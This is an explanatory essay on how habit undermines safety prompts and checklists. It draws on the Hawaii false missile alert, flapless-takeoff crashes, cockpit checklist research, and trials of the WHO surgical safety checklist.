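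Many overrides are correct, so this figure doesn't measure how often people click without thinking. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, another 2026 review, gives several legitimate reasons for an override, such as a duplicate message or a known exception. An earlier review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, covered 23 studies in which experts judged whether each override was justified. For drug interactions, the share they considered appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent across studies. An override rate is therefore very weak evidence about safety unless someone also examines what people were overriding.

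A doctor can be right to override a warning and still do it without thinking. Suppose a doctor dismisses 19 harmless warnings in half a second each. All 19 overrides count as appropriate, but by making them the doctor has learned to dismiss the twentieth warning too.

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* reviews studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 and describes the benefit of drug interaction warnings to patients as unproven, even though the software that produces them is widespread.

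### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Officials first said that an employee had accidentally clicked the wrong item on a confusing menu, which would have been a slip. State and federal inquiries later rejected that explanation (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, Wiley (2018) described the events for the Federal Communications Commission, which investigated the alert. At 8:05 the night supervisor began an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message to the officers who had just come on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but wrongly included the sentence "this is not a drill" in between. The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was not there to supervise.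 One officer reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 this officer opened a menu that listed test and live alerts together, chose a live one, and clicked "yes" in a box that read, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

The confirmation box had the same wording for tests and live alerts. If someone had chosen the live alert by accident during a drill, they could easily have confirmed it out of habit. The agency had been running an unusual number of unannounced drills, so its officers had plenty of practice at answering the prompt. Software at other agencies distinguishes tests from live alerts with a different log-in, colours or watermarks.

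But this officer seems to have made a mistake, not a slip. Someone who believes that a missile is on its way intends to send a live alert, and so answers "yes" honestly. A clearer box with the word "LIVE" in red would have got the same reply. Investigators could not be certain that the officer believed the threat was real, because the officer refused to speak to them and they had only a written statement that the agency passed on. They did note that the officer correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that, according to the state's own investigation, the officer had confused drills with real events before.

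Someone who knew it was a drill could have stopped the alert, and the other officers who heard the recording did know. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. The agency has since required this for both tests and live alerts.

The error was also hard to undo. The agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped further transmission but did not remove the warning from anyone's phone. It had no procedure for correcting a false alert and no message ready. Staff had to discuss which kind of message to use, check this with the federal emergency agency and write the text. The correction went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

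### When a prompt keeps its force

Rarity helps because a box that people seldom see is less likely to become part of a routine. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) tracked a warning about certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. The warning appeared 2,361 times in five years, an average of fewer than 500 times a year. Clinicians accepted it 60 percent of the time in both 2020 and 2024, with no significant change in between. This contrasts with the decline in the Philadelphia trial, but yearly totals can't show whether individual doctors became less attentive, because new staff may have joined as others got used to the warning.

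The same warning was also specific, since it depended on the patient's own test result and did not appear for everyone who needed a painkiller. Clinicians overrode only about 4 percent of the warnings when the patient had not taken this type of drug before, but 60 percent when the patient had. Some of them may have been renewing a prescription out of habit, while others may have reasoned that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. If the second explanation is the main one, a designer could make the warning more specific by leaving out patients who have tolerated the drug.

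Making prompts rare and specific is of limited use if users can always confirm with one click. A good prompt requires an answer that changes each time and depends on what the person means to do. Some programs make users type "DELETE" before they erase something. This slows people down, but the word is always the same, so they can learn to type it as automatically as they click "Yes". (An "Allow" button for an AI agent's actions has the same problem.) Typing the file's name is better, provided the prompt doesn't display the name for the user to copy. The worker clearing out old files on a Friday would then type the name of last year's budget, and the program would not delete this year's.

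## Aircraft checklists at changes of phase

Unlike a confirmation prompt, which appears whenever a program receives a certain command, a checklist is used at a particular point in the work. Between leaving the gate and taking off, for example, pilots compare the aircraft with a written list of how it should be set up. Airlines have relied on checklists for decades, and hospitals later adopted them for surgery. But a crew that runs the same list several times a day may start to recite it without looking at anything.

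### The crash of the Model 299

On 30 October 1935, Boeing's Model 299, a prototype four-engined bomber, took off from Wright Field in Dayton, Ohio. Schamel recounts in *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About* that it had beaten its competitors in every earlier evaluation, and people were already talking about an order for 185 to 220 aircraft. After takeoff, its nose kept rising until it stalled and crashed. The Army pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died.

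The investigating board, whose findings appear in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), ruled out structural or engine failure. The crew had taken off with the elevator, the hinged tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, still locked. Earlier aircraft used a piece of wood with a red streamer as a lock, but the Model 299 had internal locks that the pilot released from the cockpit. In the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, a survivor who appears to be the co-pilot, Donald Putt, says that neither he nor Hill released them. The board was less certain and thought the pilot might have pressed the handle only partway, or the mechanism might have jammed, though there was no evidence that it ever had.

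If Putt was right, the new design had added a step to a familiar routine and removed the streamer that used to remind people of it. Nothing else would have alerted the crew, because the aircraft rolled almost normally. The board thought it unlikely that any pilot would have discovered the locked controls in time.

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) mentions checklists on US Air Service aircraft in 1920, so Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* goes a little too far in crediting this accident with creating the checklist. But the crash was a strong argument for using checklists, because the crew was very experienced and the step was easy.

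### How a checklist works

A checklist lists the intended steps on paper, so pilots don't have to recall them. US regulations require airlines to design the procedure so that a crew member "will not need to rely upon his memory for items to be checked".

The crew runs each checklist at a pause or change of phase, such as starting the engines or approaching the runway. This helps prevent the failure in Freed and Remington's model, in which the operator never tries to recall the intention. A pilot only has to remember to take out the checklist and can then read the items from it.

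The checklist turns an abstract goal, "ready for takeoff", into items that pilots can check directly against the controls. For "flaps 15", they compare the required setting with the actual position of the flap lever.

With a read-and-do list, one pilot reads each item and the other carries it out. Airlines use these lists mostly for emergencies, and most prefer a verifying list for routine work. The pilots first set the controls from memory, in a fixed sweep across the panels called a flow, and then use the verifying list to check the most critical ones. If a pilot skips a line on a read-and-do list, nothing else in the procedure will catch the omission. An item on a verifying list is left undone only if the crew misses it both in the flow and on the list.

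Crews usually run a verifying list by challenge and response. One pilot reads out "flaps", both pilots look at the flap controls, and the other pilot replies with the setting. Degani and Wiener point out that the list backs up the pilots' memory and each pilot backs up the other. Neither backup works if the pilots don't look at the controls.

### Length, order and placement

After a 1987 crash at Detroit, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked for research into whether some ways of presenting a checklist work better than others. AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023) describes this as the start of NASA's work on checklists. One of the NASA researchers, Earl Wiener, had told the Detroit investigators that he knew of no research on checklist design.

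Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and read incident reports. They did not run an experiment or calculate error rates, so their guidelines are informed judgments about what should work.

One problem was the length of the lists, which on some older aircraft had 76 items to check before the first engine start of the day. Pilots who fly several short trips a day may respond by checking only the items they consider critical, or by skipping the flow and setting the switches as they read the checklist. Managers made the lists longer by adding an item whenever something went wrong, which Degani and Wiener compared to using the checklist as a dumping site.

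Degani and Wiener observed six crews on the Boeing 757, which had a very short checklist at this airline, and two of them skipped the in-flight checklists on one leg. The researchers suspected that the pilots found the list short enough to memorize. But these were also short flights at the end of the day, and six crews are too few to establish the cause.

They recommended ordering the items to follow the layout of the cockpit, so that the pilots' eyes and hands move steadily from one panel to the next. They also wanted the most critical items near the top, because captains usually call for a list when things are quiet, and an interruption becomes more likely as the minutes pass. Where these two rules conflict, the critical items should come first.

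A checklist can be a dangerous distraction, so it matters where the aircraft is when the crew runs it. In one report, two pilots were busy with their pre-takeoff checklist as they approached a runway that the captain mistook for a taxiway. He saw another aircraft begin its takeoff and braked just short of its path. Degani and Wiener therefore wanted crews to finish the taxi checklist as close to the gate as possible.

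But an early check can go out of date. The right flap setting depends on the aircraft's weight and the runway, and the assigned runway can change while the aircraft is taxiing. In 1969, after a Pan American jet crashed on a takeoff without flaps, the NTSB asked for checklists that would remind crews of critical items immediately before takeoff. Degani and Wiener recommended checking one or two such items early and again before takeoff. They advised against repeating many more, because pilots might take the repeats less seriously.

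Interruptions are especially harmful with a paper card, which doesn't show how far the crew has got. Some airlines told pilots to say "hold" and name the item where they stopped, but most of the pilots interviewed said they rarely did. Other pilots kept a thumb beside the current line. Degani and Wiener cite an estimate from a handbook for nuclear power plants that people make errors on about 1% of items when they can't tick them off, and 0.3% when they can.

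Finally, they wanted pilots to reply with the actual value of a setting instead of "checked" or "set". One crew had left the speed markers at their landing values before a takeoff. When the item came up, the pilot saw markers that looked normally arranged and replied "checked and set". Reading out the speeds would have given both pilots a chance to notice the error.

### The flaps item on two departures

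Flaps and slats are movable surfaces on the back and front edges of the wings. Pilots extend them for takeoff to get more lift at low speed. An aircraft taxis just as well with them retracted, so pilots can't feel on the ground that they have forgotten to extend them.

*Hidden Complexities of Cockpit Operations* (Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi, 2009) describes the steps of a normal departure. The captain says "Flaps 5, taxi clearance". The first officer sets the flaps, verifies their position and radios for clearance, and then the crew runs the checklist. Suppose the first officer forgets to move the flap lever. A few minutes later the crew reaches "flaps" on the taxi checklist, and both pilots look at the gauge, which reads zero. The first officer moves the lever to 5 and the flight continues.

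Suppose the controller changes the runway just as the captain asks for flaps. The new runway may need a different setting, so the first officer leaves the lever at zero and starts looking up the figures. Meanwhile, the aircraft starts to taxi. The captain normally calls for the taxi checklist on leaving the ramp, but the first officer is still busy. By the time the figures are ready, the aircraft is well along the taxiway, where nothing reminds either pilot of the checklist. They reach the runway, run a short before-takeoff checklist that doesn't mention flaps, and begin the takeoff as usual.

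The verifying list was supposed to catch an omission from the flow. But the runway change that made the first officer postpone setting the flaps also made the crew miss the list, so the check was not independent of the error. Repeating the flaps item on the before-takeoff list would give the pilots another chance to catch the omission, when seeing the runway would remind them to run the list.

A captain described a similar departure in a report that Degani and Wiener quote. At his old airline, the first officer extended the flaps automatically when the ramp agent waved the aircraft off. After another airline bought the company, first officers had to wait for the captain's command. On this flight the captain was taxiing on one engine to save fuel, and the new rules did not allow the taxi checklist with only one engine running. He called for the before-takeoff checklist as he rolled onto the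 runway, with another aircraft about to land. When he advanced the power levers, a recorded voice said "flaps/slats".

The takeoff configuration warning sounds when a pilot applies takeoff power with the flaps or certain other controls in the wrong position. It works even if both pilots have forgotten the checklist, and it leaves them time to stop.

### Three takeoffs without flaps

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists 156 deaths. The crew had not extended the flaps or slats, and according to the NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988), they had not done the taxi checklist either.

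Other Northwest pilots told investigators that they usually completed that checklist within a minute or two of starting to move. On Flight 255, new weather information and a check of the runway data took up those minutes. When the pilots had finished, the aircraft was in a part of the airport where they didn't normally begin the list. The captain never called for it, and the first officer didn't prompt him as he was supposed to. The NTSB suggested that the first officer may have put off setting the flaps until he knew which runway they would use, but could not establish this.

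The takeoff warning did not sound because it had no electrical power, and investigators never found out why the power was missing. The NTSB recommended an investigation of how circuit breakers fail, and a modification so that a light on the overhead panel would indicate to pilots that the warning system had failed.

Just over a year later, on 31 August 1988, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed on takeoff at Dallas-Fort Worth. The Aviation Safety Network records 14 deaths among the 108 people aboard. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the pilots had chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes shortly before takeoff. Unlike the Northwest crew, they ran the checklist. The second officer called "flaps", and the first officer gave the correct reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", which described the lever, the gauge and the light for the slats. But the flaps were not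 extended. The cockpit recording shows less than a second between the challenge and the reply, too little time to check all three.

The flaps item was in the last part of the taxi checklist, which the crew was to read after a delayed engine start. The crew had started the third engine believing they were fourth in line, and within 15 seconds the tower cleared them onto the runway. They hurried through the remaining items. The takeoff warning also failed, in this case because of a faulty component.

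The Delta reply gave actual values instead of "set", as Degani and Wiener recommend. But if the flap setting is usually 15, saying "fifteen" can become as automatic as saying "set". An exact reply helps most when the value varies from flight to flight, like the patient details in the hospital trial of retyping.

On 20 August 2008, Spanair Flight 5022 crashed on takeoff from Madrid, killing 154 people. The flaps were not in the takeoff position, and the takeoff warning did not sound. The aircraft was the same type as the one in the Detroit accident 21 years earlier. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) compares the crash to the two American accidents.

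When a takeoff warning works, the crew rejects the takeoff and there is no crash to investigate, so accidents in takeoffs without flaps will nearly always involve a warning that failed. These accidents therefore aren't evidence that the warnings usually fail, and pilots have filed numerous reports of takeoffs they rejected after a configuration warning. The accidents show that a silent failure is especially dangerous, because the cockpit is also silent when the flaps are set correctly.

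### What observers saw on normal flights

Accident data don't show how often checklists fail without serious consequences. For the study in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. He recorded every deviation from written procedures that he could see, however small.

He counted 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft and the other pilot), and 314 involved other procedures, such as setting up systems. The researchers estimate that the error rate per opportunity was well under 1 percent, because each flight had so many opportunities for error. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses per flight, and crews could deviate from each in several ways.

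| Checklist deviation | Number | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Used a verifying list as read-and-do | 48 | 1 |
| Replied without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Omitted an item or did it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not call for the list | 13 | 10 |

Pilots, controllers or others corrected only 18 percent of all deviations, and 14 percent of those involving checklists. Many of the uncorrected deviations were probably too minor to mention. In a sample of 31 flights, 89 percent of deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard, but almost 9 percent put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly.

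The most common checklist deviation is treating a list meant to verify completed actions as a read-and-do list, which can cause pilots to miss some actions. In one airline's descent procedure, the flow (the sequence of actions done before the checklist) had the pilot switch on the seat-belt sign, check the cabin pressurization and check the flight instruments for failure flags. The checklist repeated only the first two, so a pilot who skipped the flow could answer every item correctly without checking the instruments.

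Crews recovered in 10 of the 13 cases where a pilot did not call for a checklist, because the other pilot could notice that it was missing. It is much harder to notice that a pilot has answered a checklist item without looking, because the answer sounds the same either way. Detection also depended on rank. When monitoring the pilot at the controls, captains caught 27.9 percent of deviations and first officers caught 12.1 percent. The study did not establish whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or were less willing to mention them.

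Only one person made the observations, so nobody could check his reliability. He used the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking, and he didn't interview them about their reasons.

### When the checklist becomes the routine

Dismukes and Berman argue that running a checklist becomes automatic, just as the actions it is supposed to check do. After hundreds of flights, a pilot can answer the challenge "flaps" out of habit, without looking. Pilots may also mistake a memory of setting the flaps on an earlier flight, perhaps only a few hours before, for a memory of setting them on the current one. This is an interpretation based on earlier psychology, since the researchers couldn't observe these mental processes, but it fits the one-second reply on the Delta flight. Most of the pilots whom Degani and Wiener interviewed likewise said that checklists often became an automatic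 routine, which some called a "sing-song".

A pilot who expects the flap lever to be at 5, because it usually is, can glance at it when it is at zero and see 5. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". They say that a gaze of less than 0.3 seconds is too short to process what is there.

In one incident, a capture error defeated the whole procedure. A crew was planning a takeoff in 95°F (35°C) heat with the aircraft close to its maximum weight. They usually took off with flaps 1, but their calculations showed that this time they needed flaps 5, and both pilots acknowledged it. Both then set their speed markers for flaps 1. They also set the flaps to 1 and confirmed "flaps 1" on the takeoff checklist, checking the lever against their habit instead of their plan. Halfway down the runway, one of them realized what had happened and moved the lever to 5.

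A pilot's reply can also be true of one control but wrong about the checklist item as a whole. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes an imaginary pilot who hears "Pressurization?", looks at one selector on a panel of six switches and two selectors, and replies "Set". An actual error with this item contributed to the loss of a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus in 2005. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the pressurization on manual. The pilots missed this in their preflight checks and on two checklists. When the cabin altitude warning sounded, they apparently mistook it for the takeoff configuration warning. They kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died.

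Careless checking is hard to unlearn because it rarely has consequences. The flaps are almost always set correctly, whether or not the pilot looks at them. Dismukes and Berman therefore doubt that telling pilots to follow procedures will help much. They suggest, but did not test, splitting up items that cover several controls, pointing at the control being checked, and having instructors introduce errors in the simulator so that pilots find out when they have stopped checking.

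Many airlines had already revised their checklists using Degani and Wiener's advice, and the new designs seemed considerably better to Dismukes and Berman. In 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration expanded its guidance to cover monitoring, and many airlines renamed the "pilot not flying" the "monitoring pilot". The better checklists and clearer job title probably helped, but pilots still replied without looking.

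### Checklists that sense the controls

An electronic checklist can keep the crew's place. The simpler kind displays the items and marks those that pilots have acknowledged, so a skipped item stays visible. But a pilot can still acknowledge an item without looking at it.

A more advanced kind of checklist senses the position of some controls. On one manufacturer's version, completed items appear in green and unfinished ones in white, so the crew can go straight to the unfinished ones. If the flaps are still up, the flaps item stays white even if the pilots say or believe they are set. Dismukes and Berman also described a coming generation that would sound a tone and light a warning if the crew entered the next phase of flight without completing certain lists. The warning would help a crew like Northwest's, who never started the list.

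There is little direct evidence for these systems. In a 1982 simulator experiment that Degani and Wiener cite, pilots made significantly fewer errors with a sensing checklist than with a paper one, but took longer. Only one of the 60 flights that Berman observed had an electronic checklist, so he and Dismukes couldn't compare electronic and paper checklists.

Airlines also disagreed about how far to trust the sensors. Boeing's normal checklist for the 757 omitted items that the aircraft's computer monitored. Some airlines put them back, and one had 50 items to check between engine start and takeoff, while another had 13. Those who wanted the longer list pointed to the failed warnings on the Northwest and Delta flights. Their concern was reasonable, but a longer list also gives pilots more items to recite without looking.

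A sensing checklist also needs data on the required state. It can detect fairly easily that raised flaps are wrong, because an airliner normally needs some flaps for takeoff. But on the hot day when the crew needed flaps 5, a system that accepted any normal takeoff setting would have shown flaps 1 in green. To catch the error, the system would have needed the setting that the pilots had calculated before they selected flaps 1 out of habit.

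## Surgical checklists and what the trials found

No sensor in an operating room can detect that a surgeon is about to open the wrong knee, so surgical checklists rely on people talking to each other. The best-known list is a 19-item one from the World Health Organization (WHO), which published its guidelines for safe surgery in 2008. The team stops three times to confirm the items aloud, much as pilots do with a verifying list.

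Each pause comes just before a step that makes mistakes harder to correct. A patient under anaesthetic can't tell the team that they have the wrong knee. An incision in the wrong place is permanent, and removing a sponge left inside a patient who has gone to the ward requires another operation.

| Pause | Items that can catch a slip | Items for planning and teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia | The patient has confirmed their identity, the site and the operation; the site has a mark; the oxygen monitor is on and working | Allergies, breathing problems, and preparations for heavy blood loss |
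| Time out, before the incision | Patient, site and operation; antibiotics within the past hour; the right patient's scans on display | Everyone gives their name and role; surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses go over their concerns |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | Counts of needles, sponges and instruments; the label on any specimen | Equipment faults and concerns about recovery |

The split between the columns is rough, since asking about an allergy could also stop someone from giving a usual drug out of habit.

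Suppose a surgeon has repaired four right-sided hernias this morning and the fifth patient's is on the left. The surgeon walks to the same side of the table as before. At the time-out, a nurse reads "left" from the consent form, the team looks for the mark, and the surgeon moves. The team introductions can't detect this slip, but a nurse who has already spoken during them may find it easier to object.

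### Eight hospitals before and after

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, New Delhi and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterward. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

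A before-and-after study like this cannot show that the checklist caused the improvement. Hospitals may have been getting better anyway, although the study took less than a year, a short time for a change of that size. Staff may also work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them, which is called the Hawthorne effect. The improvement appeared whether or not an observer was in the operating room, but teams without an observer could still have known about the study.

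Besides reading out the checklist, three of the hospitals moved the antibiotic dose from the ward, where delays were common, to the operating room. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 percent, which by itself should prevent many infections.

Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including the antibiotics, the sponge count and a spoken check of the patient and site. Teams completed all six for 34.2 percent of patients before the checklist and 56.7 percent after it. But at individual hospitals, complications did not simply fall as completion rose. One hospital in a high-income country was already completing all six steps for 94.1 percent of its patients, and that rate hardly changed. Its complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent, which the few missed steps can't explain. The new introductions and briefings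 might explain the drop, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams did them. The Hawthorne effect or chance could also explain it.

### No clear benefit in Ontario

In July 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after. It covered 101 hospitals, with 109,341 procedures before adoption and 106,370 after. Adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

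This was another before-and-after study, so it has some of the same weaknesses, but it has the advantage of including nearly every hospital in the province. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. If each hospital had studied only itself, the six that improved would have been more likely to publish.

Critics mostly blamed poor use of the checklist. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100 percent of operations, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted this in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. His doubt was probably justified, because when a Dutch hospital made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it in full for only 39 percent of operations. But nobody watched the Ontario teams, so there is no direct evidence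 of how they used it, and almost any safety measure that fails could be defended by saying that people used it poorly.

The Dutch data support the critics less than they first seem to. The odds of death fell by 77 percent among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist, and did not fall among the rest. Much of that gap must come from differences between the patients, because teams are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, and emergency patients are more likely to die.

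Another objection was that three months is too short, but Haynes and colleagues found a large effect even though they resumed collecting data in the first week of checklist use. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

Low risk is a better explanation, but only a partial one. About 61 percent of the Ontario procedures were day surgery and a fifth were on the eye, so there were few deaths to prevent. But emergency patients had a much higher risk of death, and their death rate fell only from 4.51 to 4.12 percent. This relative fall of about 9 percent was the same as for everyone else, and it was not significant either. If the checklist could halve deaths, the rate among emergency patients should have fallen much further.

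The remaining possibility is that the checklist had a small effect. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. That range leaves room for a worthwhile benefit, but rules out anything like the halving in the eight hospitals. If the fall from 0.71 to 0.65 percent was real and the checklist caused it, about 64 fewer patients died in those three months.

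There is also good reason to expect less from the checklist in Canada. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), the researchers replied to their critics that accreditors had long required hospitals to mark the site and verify the patient's identity, and that oxygen monitors had been standard for decades. They also found it odd that so few people considered that the checklist might not have worked. The explanation is probably that the checklist added little to what teams already did and that some teams rushed through it for that reason.

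### A randomized rollout in Norway

Randomizing single operations would be awkward, because a surgeon who used the checklist in one operation might repeat the checks from memory in the next. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), avoided this problem with a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group starts without the checklist and adopts it at a different time. They drew lots to decide the order for five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, and a new specialty began every three to four weeks.

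At most points in the rollout, some specialties had the checklist and others did not. If complications had been falling everywhere for some other reason, they should have fallen in both groups. Each specialty can also be compared with itself before and after it got the checklist.

Complications fell from 19.9 percent of 2,212 operations to 12.4 percent of 3,083. The paper's headline figure is lower, at 11.5 percent, because it leaves out the 820 operations where teams skipped some or all of the list. The 12.4 percent figure is fairer because it includes those operations, which avoids the problem in the Dutch data. Patients also went home 0.8 days sooner on average. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but that could easily be due to chance.

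This trial is the strongest evidence that the checklist prevents complications, but it randomized only five specialties. The mix of patients also shifted. Orthopaedic surgery, which had far fewer complications than heart and chest surgery, made up 33 percent of operations before the checklist and 55 percent of those in which teams used the whole list. After adjusting for this and other differences, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were about twice as high without the checklist. They did not calculate how similar outcomes were within each specialty, so the confidence interval may be too narrow.

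The results of other studies are just as mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients whose surgical teams had training and coaching along with the checklist. The death rate barely changed, from 0.9 to 1.0 percent. Wound infections after bowel surgery fell by half, but those in the six other specialties did not change significantly.

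More recent reviews don't resolve this. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, from 2026, describes checklists as associated with fewer complications and deaths across many specialties. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery*, from 2025, selected studies partly by citation count, which favours the famous early results. Both are narrative reviews, so neither can establish how large the effect is.

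### Missed steps in simulated emergencies

A checklist directly changes whether people do the steps, and only indirectly affects deaths and complications. Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues (2024), in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, describe a 2013 trial that counted the steps. Seventeen operating-room teams went through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its scenarios with a crisis checklist and the rest from memory. Physicians then watched videos of the simulations and scored 47 key steps.

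Teams missed 23 percent of the steps when working from memory and 6 percent with the checklist, and every team did better with it. Because each team worked both ways, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. This is convincing evidence that the checklist caused the improvement, at least in a simulator where people expect an emergency. The reviewers could presumably see on the video when a team had the checklist, though a physician who didn't know the hypothesis re-scored a sample.

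These are read-and-do lists, whereas the WHO checklist is for verifying. A team that sees a given emergency once every several years has no strong routine for it, so most of the missed steps were probably failures of memory or knowledge rather than capture errors.

People did not always use the list when it was in the room. Some participants started with the checklist and put it down in the middle of the crisis. Two American hospital organizations put the lists in their operating rooms. In a later survey, which only 19 percent of staff answered, 17 percent of respondents had been involved in a case where someone used them.

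### Ticking the box

A completed checklist shows only that somebody marked it complete. The same research group also wrote a list for operations that use a tube, called a shunt, to drain fluid from the brain. Infection is a common problem with shunts, so one item asked the team to discuss keeping the number of people in the room low. Observers watched 17 operations before the list was introduced and 16 after. The item counted as done if the team discussed it, which happened in 6 percent of operations before and 25 percent after. The number of people in the room did not change, even with a sign on the door.

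Teams addressed every item in only 9 of the 16 operations. Most missed items came at the end, before closing the wound or before the patient left. Gawande and colleagues think this is because the end of an operation has no clear moment to stop for the checks. Before an incision, everyone is waiting for the surgeon to start, but by the end people are busy with different jobs. They report the same problem with the WHO's sign out.

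A larger gap between paperwork and practice appears in gallbladder surgery, where operations can be checked on video. In *Intraoperative time out to promote the implementation of the critical view* (Mascagni, Rodríguez-Luna and colleagues, 2021), reviewers compared surgeons' written reports with video of the operations at a hospital in Strasbourg. In the first year of the study, 96.7 percent of the reports described identifying the duct and the artery that the surgeon has to cut, so an audit of the reports alone would have found almost nothing to fix. On video, only 54.1 percent of the operations showed clearly that these two structures, and no others, entered the gallbladder. The gap doesn't mean that the surgeons were lying, because the reviewers' standard was stricter than the wording of a typical report, and many surgeons probably believed they had seen enough.

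### Five seconds before the cut

To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct. The two ducts can look alike, and cutting the main one seriously harms the patient. According to figures that Mascagni and colleagues cite, a visual illusion causes 97 percent of the major injuries. This misperception is closer to a mistake than to a slip, but a surgeon who expects to see the cystic duct is in much the same position as a pilot who expects to see the flaps down.

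The recommended protection is the "critical view of safety". The surgeon clears the fat and tissue around the duct and artery, separates the lowest part of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirms that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Surgeons know about this view but often don't achieve it, in Strasbourg and elsewhere. In *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a separate study with 160 usable videos, surgeons achieved the full view in 18 percent of operations on patients without inflammation and 10 percent of those on patients with it.

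In December 2018, two of the Strasbourg researchers gave a short talk at a morning staff meeting. They asked surgeons to stop for five seconds before clipping or cutting, point out the parts of the view, and name them to the assistant. The idea came partly from pointing and calling, and the study cites *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* in support.

The researchers compared 171 operations from the year before the talk with 172 from the year after. Among operations where the surgeon didn't switch to another method, the share with the full view rose from 15.9 to 44.1 percent. Surgeons also switched more often, in 15.7 percent of operations after the talk compared with 8.2 percent before. That may be a good sign, since surgeons should consider switching when the anatomy isn't clear.

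The median time before the first clip rose by almost six minutes, far longer than the pause itself. More of the later patients had previously had an inflamed gallbladder, which may account for some of the extra time. Surgeons who knew they would have to name the structures also seem to have spent longer exposing them, in which case the pause worked mainly by changing what they did beforehand.

The rate reached almost 70 percent soon after the talk but had settled at about 45 percent by the end of the year. Surgeons therefore knew how to get the view, and the researchers suspect that they gradually stopped pausing. No observer was in the operating room to check whether they paused at all. This was a before-and-after study at one hospital, and the surgeons knew that cameras were recording them, although the cameras were there in both years.

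No major bile duct injuries occurred in either year, but 343 operations are too few to show a difference in such a rare injury. Two patients had complications before the talk and four after it, too few to support much of a conclusion.

*The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a 2025 review, recommends pausing at more points, including on entering the abdomen and whenever the anatomy is unclear. At each pause, the assistant pulls the camera back and the surgeon finds five fixed landmarks. The wider view could help a surgeon fixated on the wrong structure. But more pauses also give surgeons more chances to get used to them, and the Strasbourg surgeons seem to have got used to a single pause within a year.

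### Outcomes and slips

The Norwegian trial is fairly good evidence that introducing a checklist can reduce complications, but the results from Ontario are good evidence that it doesn't always do so. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because Ontario had no fall comparable to the large one in the eight hospitals, and the Norwegian trial was too small to show whether checklists reduce deaths.

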